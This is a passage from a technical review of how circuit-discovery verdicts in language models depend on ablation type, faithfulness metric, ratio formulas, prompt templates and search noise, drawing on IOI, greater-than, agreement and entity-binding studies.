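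This reversal misled researchers even though it was not due to chance. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on the compiled models. Their answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but the searches used resample ablation or approximated it, and all three seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the two other methods to work on edges and scored all three against the edges needed under resample ablation. Each then recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher counts working out positions as part of the task.

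### The IOI circuit under other ablations

When a verdict changes with the metric or ablation, it is harder in trained models to tell whether the two tests measure different things or one of them is mistaken. Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it, and the heads inside it at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Miller and colleagues found that the score depended heavily on these choices.

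Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%, so the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This is the closest test of what Wang and colleagues proposed, because they described their circuit as a set of edges. Ablating only the other heads leaves every connection among the circuit's own heads intact, including those the published circuit leaves out, so the 87% belongs to a larger circuit than the published one. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges whenever the circuit consists of edges.

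Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can appear to recover all of a model's performance with only half of the helpful components if it also leaves out the components that lower performance. For the same reason, a score above 100% doesn't show that the circuit includes every helpful component.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was clear for heads (p = 0.00001) but could have been chance for edges. A likely reason for the lower scores is that resample ablation uses a value from one other prompt, which carries that prompt's names, so it adds wrong information as well as removing the right information. Mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, which carries no particular name.

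This may also explain why the score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. A mean over one prompt is resample ablation, and a mean over seven still contains traces of seven sets of names. It is hard to argue that changing the number of prompts changes the question being studied, since there is little reason to care how the circuit performs with a seven-prompt mean in particular. A mean over a few prompts is a poor estimate of the full mean, and it biases the score downwards.

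The replacement value can also change the accuracy of a fully ablated model. In another of their cases, a model must say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered for that athlete. A circuit that scores 33% has therefore recovered nothing if the rest of the model was mean-ablated, but a third of the answers if it was resample-ablated.

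Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same combination of choices. As a result, faithfulness scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even when they are all percentages.

### Ratios with small denominators

The IOI score also depends on the order of two arithmetic steps. If Fᵢ is the circuit's logit difference on prompt i and Mᵢ is the full model's, there are two ways to summarize recovery:

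ratio of averages = Σ Fᵢ / Σ Mᵢ

average of ratios = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ / Mᵢ).

Wang and colleagues calculated recovery as the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues computed both this and the average of ratios, which gave substantially higher scores because some prompts have small denominators. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, recovery is 10,100%, although the two differ by only one logit. Some IOI prompts had recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent.

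Wu and colleagues argue that these extreme values are mostly harmless. To test whether they arose because a circuit found by averaging over many prompts fits some of them badly, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Unfaithfulness still reached about 20 on one subject–verb agreement prompt, while most prompts from the same template had low values. Prompts with small denominators had worse unfaithfulness but tended to have smaller absolute gaps between circuit and model.

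The ratio gets worse because the gap shrinks more slowly than the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to "selective contribution scaling", in which the most important edges lose much of their contribution when the model's effect is weaker, while the many minor edges lose little. Suppose that on one prompt the ten edges in a circuit contribute 9 and all the others together contribute 1, so the circuit misses 10% of the total. On a prompt with a weaker effect, the same ten edges contribute 1 and the others 0.8. The circuit now misses 44%, even though the shortfall has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Wu and colleagues found the correlations that this account predicts on IOI, greater-than and agreement prompts in two models.

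This is a good reason to prefer the ratio of averages, which equals the average of the per-prompt ratios weighted by Mᵢ. A prompt on which the model's logit difference is 0.01 then gets 1/350 of the weight of one on which it is 3.5. Wu and colleagues add that search methods average edge scores over prompts, so they favor a circuit that reproduces the total effect, which is what the ratio of averages measures.

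Small denominators don't explain all of the variation, though. Miller and colleagues also report that the middle half of the IOI prompts spans up to 50 percentage points of recovery, which a few extreme values can't produce. Neither formula reveals this kind of error. If the model scores 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 0 on one and 6 on the other, both formulas give 100%. The average absolute gap, 3 logits in this example, would reveal the error and has no denominator that can approach zero.

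### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

Changing the metric can reverse the ranking of heads by importance. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other words together 49.6%, which is close to GPT-2 small's average on IOI prompts. The table compares three invented heads.

| Effect of ablating the head | Drop in logit difference | Drop in probability of "Mary" | KL divergence |
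|---|---|---|---|
| Head A: both names' logits fall by 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Head B: the logit of "John" rises by 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head C: the logit of "Mary" rises by 1 | −1 | −0.23 | 0.12 |

A researcher who applied the KL cutoff of 0.0575 that ACDC used on IOI would keep heads A and C and discard B. The researcher would instead keep B and discard A with any cutoff between 0 and 1 on the drop in logit difference. Neither verdict is a mistake, because head A affects how the model completes the sentence but not its choice between the two names.

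Other disagreements come from a defect in one of the metrics. Zhang and Nanda documented such a defect in 2023. They ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI prompts, restored one head at a time to its value from the original prompt, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. When the corruption swapped one name for the other, logit difference and KL divergence both detected the IOI circuit's two negative heads, but probability missed one of them, head 11.10.

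Probability can miss harmful heads because it can't go below zero. On the corrupted prompts, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 cutoff. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the metric missed both harmful heads. This is an error rather than a difference of purpose, because nobody would choose probability in order to exclude harmful heads.

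Zhang and Nanda also found that changing the metric reversed a result about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the subject with random noise and restored MLP blocks at different tokens. The effects at the subject's last token were 1.74 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that probability can distort such comparisons because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

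Logit difference can also mislead. If a corrupted prompt makes the model favour the wrong answer, any damage that flattens the output will raise the logit difference and look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they treat agreement among metrics as stronger evidence than a result on any single one.

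KL divergence can fail for numerical reasons. Wu and colleagues got infinite values in Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some tiny probabilities to exactly zero. Working with log-probabilities throughout should avoid this. The scale can also be wrong. Méloux and colleagues report an average divergence of about 0.000009 for IOI circuits that disagree with the model on 69% of prompts. On a prompt with a divergence that small, no token's probability can differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points, which would rarely change the answer. The software may have averaged over the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary instead of summing, in which case the real figure is about 1.2. Anyone who borrows a KL cutoff from another study should first check whether that study summed or averaged over the vocabulary.

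### Different ways of scoring the edges

Méloux and colleagues tested seven ways of finding a circuit with attribution patching, using the same data each time, and compared each resulting circuit with a median circuit for the task. These are the results for the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where the median circuit has 28 edges. The number of shared edges follows from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

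| Method | Edges | Shared with median circuit | Jaccard index | Disagrees with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| Gradients at the two endpoints only | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| The same, with the median score over prompts | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| The same, with mean ablation | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
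| The same, with a separate mean for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |

Méloux and colleagues highlight the index of 0.086 and describe the two circuits as almost disjoint. But the circuits differ both in the ablation and in whether the researcher sums an edge's scores over the prompts or takes their median. Changing only the ablation gives the 16-edge circuit, which lies entirely inside the 28-edge one, so their index of 0.571 is the highest possible for circuits of those sizes. Most of the difference must therefore come from using the median. Switching to the median arguably changes the question, because an edge that matters on a third of the prompts can have a large total score and a median near zero.

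The lowest index for this model, 0.071, comes from IOI, where a nine-edge circuit and the six-edge median circuit share one edge. A second shared edge would have raised the index to 0.15. The cautions about the bootstrap results apply here too, since the circuits for this model have only 3 to 33 edges and the IOI ones disagree with the model on 69–82% of prompts. In the version of Llama without instruction training, one IOI comparison gave an index of just 0.016 because one circuit had 448 edges and the other had 7, all of which were among the 448.

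GPT-2 small gives a fairer test on IOI, since its circuits disagree with the model on only 10–14% of prompts. Switching between resample and mean ablation left all 20 edges of the circuit unchanged, as did taking the median. But when Méloux and colleagues interpolated activations instead of inputs, they got a circuit of five edges, only one of which was among the 20. This counts against the reliability of the verdicts, because both kinds of interpolation are supposed to approximate the effect of the same ablation, so a researcher can't attribute the difference to their measuring different effects.

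They also varied the strength of a single kind of corruption in GPT-2 small, adding random noise to the input embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. They interpret this as a shift from finding edges that respond to small disturbances to finding edges that respond to large ones.

That reading is reasonable as long as the model still works in its usual way, but Zhang and Nanda have evidence that strong noise disrupts how it works. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping a name in the prompt kept this pattern, with the names' roles exchanged, but noise made the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after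 noise. A researcher who uses noise may therefore be studying a model that no longer performs the task as the circuit describes.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a standard choice of replacement value. They distinguish two ways ablation does damage. Deletion removes information the component carried about the prompt, while spoofing inserts misleading information, as when a resampled head supplies the names from another prompt. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so they look for the replacement that does the least additional damage.

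If D(a) is the average KL divergence from the intact model when the component always has the value a, then

a* = the value of a that minimises D(a)

optimal-ablation drop = D(a*).

No formula gives a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean. The drop at a* can't exceed the drop from any other ablation whose replacement is unrelated to the prompt. Such an ablation draws its values from some distribution (zero ablation always draws zero), so its drop is an average of D(a) over that distribution, which can't be lower than the minimum of D(a).

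If a head's drop exceeds a KL cutoff under optimal ablation, it must also exceed that cutoff under zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a random prompt, so the verdict that the head matters survives a switch to any of these. The guarantee doesn't cover resampling from a matched prompt, such as the same IOI sentence with different names, because that replacement still carries information about the original prompt.

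For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the optimal-ablation drop was 11% of the zero-ablation drop, 33% of the mean-ablation drop and 18% of the random-prompt drop. Li and Janson attribute the rest of each drop to spoofing, the harm done by the replacement itself. If they are right, a fixed cutoff on mean-ablation drops will keep many components largely because of that harm. The component ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and random prompts.

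Li and Janson also searched for the best circuits under each ablation and compared them with circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower than the manual one. Under the other ablations, circuits smaller than the manual one had divergences 84–85% lower. They take this as support for optimal ablation, since the manual circuits came from a detailed understanding of the model. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that the manual circuits are nearly right, which is part of what researchers use ablation to find out.

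In optimal ablation, the best constant still depends on the metric and the prompts. In the compiled model that counts x's, the edge is dispensable if the constant may differ between positions, because it can then supply the positional information, but not if all positions must share one constant. Choosing a* and measuring the drop on the same prompts makes the drop look too small, while stopping the optimisation early makes it look too large. Using separate test prompts removes only the first error.

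The method is best suited to testing whether the model needs the information a component carries about a particular prompt. Zero ablation can still be useful for testing whether the model relies on the component's constant output.

### What would settle the disagreement

If a verdict reverses because two ablations test different things, a researcher should be able to predict the reversal from what each ablation removes. Suppose an edge in GPT-2 small is necessary for IOI under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, and the proposed explanation is that the edge carries the information "a name comes next". The researcher could then draw the replacement activations from ordinary sentences in which the next word isn't a name. If the explanation is right, resample ablation should now lower performance on IOI too. If it doesn't, the explanation fails for that edge.

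When two methods that estimate the same quantity give opposite verdicts, researchers should measure that quantity directly. The two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 5 and 20 edges, together contain 24 distinct edges. Méloux and colleagues have computed exact effects for this model and task, so comparing those effects with the two sets of scores would show which formula scored the edges inaccurately. An interval for each edge's exact effect would also show whether there were enough prompts to rank the edges.

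## Whether a verdict survives a change of prompts

Even an exact measurement of an ablation's effect is exact only for the prompts tested, and the effect often differs a great deal between prompts. Some researchers treat these differences as noise. They think the task has one circuit, and that averaging over enough prompts will recover it. Others think the model uses different mechanisms for some prompts, so the average may describe a mechanism the model never uses on any single prompt.

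The drop on a given prompt isn't random, so variation across prompts behaves like noise only if no feature of a prompt, such as its template or the order of its names, predicts whether the drop will be large. If a feature does predict this, including on new prompts, the average drop hides a pattern.

### Two components with the same mean

Suppose half of a dataset's prompts come from one group of templates and half from another. Ablating component A lowers the logit difference by 0.4 on average in the first group and by zero in the second. Ablating component B lowers it by 0.2 in both groups. Over the whole dataset, each component has a mean drop of 0.2, so both pass a cutoff of 0.15.

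An error bar may not distinguish them either. If A's drops have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, their standard deviation over the whole dataset is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. If B's drops also have a standard deviation of 0.36, the two components get identical intervals, and adding prompts narrows both equally.

The difference appears when the mix of templates changes. If a share p of the prompts comes from the first group, A's mean drop is 0.4p, which is below the cutoff when p is under 37.5%.

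| Share from the first group | Mean drop of A | 95% interval, 2,500 prompts | Verdict on A | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.186 to 0.214 | keep | keep |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.106 to 0.134 | remove | keep |

Two researchers with these two datasets would reach opposite verdicts on A, and each would have a narrow interval well clear of the cutoff. Resampling whole templates, as described earlier, would show that the verdict is uncertain. With 15 templates, about half in each group, A's interval widens to roughly 0.10 to 0.30, which includes the cutoff. But a wide interval doesn't show which templates are responsible.

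Comparing the group averages reveals the difference with only 50 prompts from each group. At that sample size, the gap of 0.4 between A's averages has a standard error of 0.06, so it is too large to be explained by noise. Finding it requires knowing how to group the prompts, because even a million prompts would not reveal the gap to a researcher who looks only at the overall mean.

### IOI with the names in either order

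IOI prompts can be grouped by the order of the two names. In "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the right answer, Mary, is the first name in the sentence. Researchers call this order ABBA, where A is the right answer. BABA prompts open with "When John and Mary" instead. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit is systematically more faithful on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones, so its average score depends on how many of each the dataset contains.

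A gap in faithfulness doesn't show whether the mechanism differs. To find out, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in their paper *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They start from the components that directly affect the answer. When an attention head attends from one token to another, they look for the earlier components whose outputs caused this attention and the directions in the residual stream that carried the influence. They call each such contribution a signal. They repeat the search for the earlier heads, then compare prompts by how many signals their circuits share.

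In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by the 15 wordings. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. So a dataset whose prompts use similar circuits in one model can contain several groups with different circuits in another.

The name mover head 9.9 is in the circuit for both name orders in GPT-2 small but receives very different inputs. On BABA prompts, where the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". On ABBA prompts, the signals are vaguer cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. The evidence that the inputs differ is firmer, because their summaries for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity, meaning they point partly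 in opposite directions.

Ablating head 9.9 as a whole could give the same verdict for both orders, even though the head depends on different information in each. Ablating an edge from one of those four heads could, as with component A, cause a large drop in one order and none in the other. Whether a verdict holds across prompts therefore depends on the size of the part ablated. Li and Subramani measured what share of the components picked for one prompt also recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. With EAP-IG, the median over models and tasks was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for single neurons. A verdict on a neuron is therefore much more likely to depend on the prompts than a verdict on the MLP block around it, although the neurons that did recur still mattered, with a necessity of about 0.51.

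### The same heads on harder prompts

IOI also provides evidence that a model can reuse one mechanism on new prompts. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary was happy", between the opening clause, which names John and Mary, and "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so a circuit that works by discarding the repeated name should fail, but GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" by odds of about eight to one. A new circuit search on these prompts found a circuit that contained every head of the original and had a 92% edge overlap with it. With a third "Mary", the edge overlap was 85%.

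The original circuit was nevertheless unfaithful on the new prompts.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation. The published circuit specifies token positions, and its heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second "John". Mean ablation removes their input from the second "Mary". Inside the isolated circuit, those heads can therefore detect only the repetition of the wrong name, so the circuit answers with more confidence than the full model, where the heads receive both inputs. A circuit can thus fail on new prompts even when the model uses the same heads in much the same roles, because the ablation removes an input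 that didn't matter on the original prompts.

### Agreement prompts and addition problems

Subject–verb agreement shows separate circuits most clearly. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts drawn from several templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness was below 0.2, then computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

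Méloux and colleagues reported a perfect bootstrap index of 1.00 for the same model and task. The results are compatible, because resampling one set of very simple prompts doesn't test other templates.

Wu and colleagues also took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and patched it in on another, and the model came to favour singular verbs instead. This is only one case, but it shows the risk of editing a model using a circuit from different prompts.

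Sun links this kind of variation to mistakes. The 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b formed about five families, including one in which the first number has more digits and another in which the second does. A model that had fully learned that a + b equals b + a should treat these two families the same way. But swapping the operand lengths sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and accuracy was usually higher with the longer number first. This is a correlation, and harder problems might lower accuracy and change the edge scores even if the model uses the same algorithm. Still, averaging all the addition problems would have hidden a difference that matches a real weakness in the model.

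### Testing circuits on other versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the largest test of whether circuits carry over. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words:

- 7 variants of IOI, such as three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names
- 17 of entity binding, where the model reads "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what box D contains
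- 5 of addition, with two or three numbers, in symbols or words
- 3 of sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern.

Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit with EAP-IG and another 200 for testing it. The circuits kept the top 5% of edges. For variants i and j, the shortfall is

Δ(i→j) = f(circuit from j, tested on j) − f(circuit from i, tested on j),

where f is faithfulness. A transfer failed only if the shortfall exceeded the noise floor described earlier. Rai and colleagues compared variants that differed in one respect, in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

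| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Counting each direction separately, 100 of 272 transfers failed. Resampling noise in the test scores should produce only about seven.

The largest highlighted fall is in entity binding with eight boxes, in Qwen. On questions about the eighth box in the list, the circuit found on those questions had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box questions scored 0.27. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, before the fall, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, so the pair counts as a one-way transfer.

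One-way transfer is the most common outcome and the hardest to interpret. It may mean that one variant uses all the components the other does, plus some more. In Llama, for example, the circuit for three-person IOI scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, but the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person prompts. Ablating a component used only for the third person would cause almost no drop on ordinary IOI prompts, so a researcher would discard the component. Rai and colleagues note that two partly overlapping mechanisms could produce the same result, and they claim different mechanisms only for the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions.

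Those seven pairs are not equally convincing, because only a low score counts as a failure. Qwen's circuit for eight-item lists passed on two-item lists with a score of 1.98, even though it made the preference for the right answer about twice as strong as in the full model. In one of the seven pairs, the eighth-box circuit failed on questions about the third box because it scored 0.96 and the native circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour.

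The switch from names to letters in IOI is much better evidence. It failed in both directions in all three models, none of the native circuits scored above 1, and every shortfall exceeded its noise floor. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 27.0 and 12.7 percentage points, against a noise floor of 4.0.

Edge overlap would have predicted these outcomes poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even the lowest of these is far above chance.

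### One circuit from two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether a dataset with two mechanisms in it can be detected because it produces an unfaithful circuit. They deliberately mixed tasks, keeping the total at 600 prompts. The faithfulness scores for three circuits in Llama are below.

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
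| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit matches or beats both on their own tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. So the search has combined two sets of edges, which can't be seen from the score.

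All ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG gave the same pattern. Ablating each edge directly, instead of approximating its effect, also gave this pattern for IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small. With plain EAP, two of nine combinations were exceptions. In one, the single-task circuits already worked fairly well on each other's task. In the other, the mixed circuit had mostly captured addition, scoring 0.71 on it and only 0.08 on entity binding.

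The selection rule helps explain why mixing usually works. When half the prompts come from another task, the average score of an edge that only one task uses is roughly halved, as with component A. A fixed cutoff might then remove it, but the top 5% of edges can include the main edges of both tasks even at half their usual scores. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using a dataset with only 30% IOI prompts was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found using IOI prompts alone, and at 40% the two were equally faithful. A generous size limit therefore protects edges that matter on a minority of prompts, but the resulting circuit may not correspond to any one mechanism.

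### Verdicts per template and clustering

The simplest response is to report a separate verdict for each template. This would show the problem with component A, and it requires no extra runs because the researcher already has a drop for each prompt. Splitting 2,500 prompts over 15 templates leaves about 167 in each. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval for one template is about ±0.05, which is easily narrow enough to distinguish a drop of 0.4 from zero, but not a drop of 0.17 from a cutoff of 0.15. Testing every component on every template also multiplies the number of tests, so the corrections described earlier matter more.

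GPT-2 small's split by name order shows that templates may not be the right way to group prompts. Franco and colleagues instead group prompts by their traced circuits. They represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others, which, unlike an average circuit, is always one they traced on an actual prompt.

Rai and colleagues propose clustering the prompts before averaging their scores:

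1. Compute the EAP-IG score of every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means.
4. Find one circuit for each group in the usual way.

When the prompts mixed different tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, 87–100% of the prompts went into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. In four of these seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random ones. Within a task, Rai and colleagues had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants because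 the automatic method produced too many, and a researcher with an unfamiliar task wouldn't know that number.

Clustering can also create the difference it is supposed to detect. Suppose a researcher sorts component B's prompts by their drops and splits them in the middle. If the drops follow a bell curve, the upper half averages about 0.49 and the lower half about −0.09. That gap is bigger than component A's, even though the prompts in each half may have nothing in common except the size of their drops. The researcher could protect against this by finding a feature that distinguishes the halves and testing it on new prompts. Rai and colleagues take a similar precaution by testing each cluster's circuit on held-out prompts and comparing the results with random groups.

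### Reporting the worst cases

Miller and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's worst-case performance as well as its average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this for three published circuits. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all million pairs.

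| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). These failures suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. If so, those parts are necessary on some IOI prompts and inactive on most. The greater-than circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

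These numbers partly reflect a harsh test. The corrupted prompts could differ in object and place as well as in names, so the ablated edges carried more misleading information than in the original studies. Even the average divergence was high. Seven of the ten worst Docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called "file" that the circuit then wrongly predicted. A poor worst-case result can therefore come from the replacement value rather than the prompt under study.

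The maximum also keeps rising as a researcher tries more prompts, so a high percentile is better to report. Putting an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence takes only 59 independent prompts. The chance that all 59 values fall below the true percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, so the largest value can serve as the bound. Bounds that are both tight and far into the tail require many more prompts. For the 99.9th percentile at 99.9% confidence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that a researcher would need 31,236.

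### The objection that templates are unlimited

All of these remedies cover only the prompts a researcher has thought of. Wu and colleagues argue that there are endless ways to phrase a task, so if a model uses different circuits for different templates, finding a complete circuit for the task may be impossible. They also doubt that editing a circuit can reliably control a model's behavior on unfamiliar templates.

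Training might solve this, and one test used transformers with most of their weights forced to zero. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount. The sparser models may have used the same few parts for everything, so the result doesn't show that they had merged their methods for any one task.

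The objection is strong against a claim about every possible prompt but weaker against one about most prompts of a stated kind, which a sample of templates can support. If a component passes the cutoff on all of 15 randomly chosen templates, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 18% of such templates, because 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 templates, by the same arithmetic. Random sampling is difficult, however, because researchers write templates by hand and tend to write similar ones, and nobody has a list of all IOI templates to draw from.

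Many templates may also share a few circuits, as the 15 wordings did in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make claims more precise but could also make them circular. If a researcher removes every prompt on which a component does nothing, the component will look necessary for the rest. The definition is useful only if the researcher can identify the task's prompts before measuring the drops.

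### Testing for a difference in mechanism

If an ablation causes a larger drop on one group of prompts than on another, this could mean that the model uses two mechanisms, or that it uses one mechanism more strongly on the first group. Bayat Makou and colleagues combine several tests that bear on this, including whether each circuit works on the other kind of prompt. They also swap internal activations between the two kinds to see whether the rest of the model can use them. In their study, circuits from prompts with rarer and more common words looked different but passed both tests.

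Passing the tests means little if they would miss a real difference, so the researchers built a case with a known answer. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one requiring the model to copy a token from the prompt and the other requiring it to ignore the prompt and recall a memorized pairing. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two cues, and the circuit comparison detected the difference in those models. In the study of word frequency, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller one.

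Rai and colleagues found circuits on two halves of the same variant's prompts and reported how many edges the two circuits shared, but not how well each circuit did on the same test prompts. That comparison would make their transfer results easier to interpret. If the shortfalls between halves are far smaller than those between names and letters, the search itself can't explain the failures to transfer.

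Franco and colleagues' account of IOI predicts that removing the "second item" signals from the input to head 9.9 should reduce its attention to the right name on BABA prompts but have little effect on ABBA prompts. A researcher could test this by ablation, using prompts in wordings that played no part in finding the circuits. If the drops are similar in both orders, the clusters reflect something other than what the head depends on.

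## Whether unstable verdicts mean error or several equally good circuits

Two searches on the same task may return different circuits because at least one circuit contains errors, or because the model has more edges than it needs and several circuits do the task equally well. Méloux and colleagues argue that the instability they measured, "regardless of its root cause", undermines the practice of reporting a single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the cause matters. The edges in their Pythia circuits changed a great deal from one search to the next but accuracy hardly changed, so they conclude that the searches were sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits.

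Which explanation is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that a particular edge is necessary, it makes little difference whether the edge vanished from the next circuit through noise or because another edge replaced it. If the claim is only that some circuit of 2,000 edges can do the task, interchangeable circuits all support it. But the circuits have to work, and in half of Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap cases they mostly didn't, so those cases can't be explained as several equally good circuits.

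### How two redundant edges can swap verdicts

Suppose edges A and B carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC tests A first, with τ = 0.01, on two different samples of prompts.

| Sample | Rise in KL divergence from removing A | Verdict on A | Rise from then removing B | Verdict on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | remove | 0.5 | keep |
| 2 | 0.011 | keep | 0.009 | remove |

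As with the OR gate described earlier, the verdict on B depends on whether A is still in the circuit. A change of 0.002 in one measurement reversed both verdicts, yet the two finished circuits work equally well. The researcher could not have learned this from an error bar on B's drop. Both measurements of B could be very precise and still differ, because they were made in different circuits.

Noise determined which edge ACDC kept. Because the edges were redundant, that choice also changed the verdict on B, but did no harm. Without noise, ACDC would test the edges in the same order and make the same choice every time. If the edges were not redundant, ACDC could still keep a borderline edge in some runs and remove it in others, but no other edge would take its place.

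### Networks small enough to check every circuit

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of unstable circuits. Non-identifiability means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Estimator noise comes from finite samples and approximate scores, and better measurement would reduce it. They say their results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it. In GPT-2 small, for example, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters, as they would if the search were switching between a few alternatives, but a handful of borderline edges could produce the same clusters.

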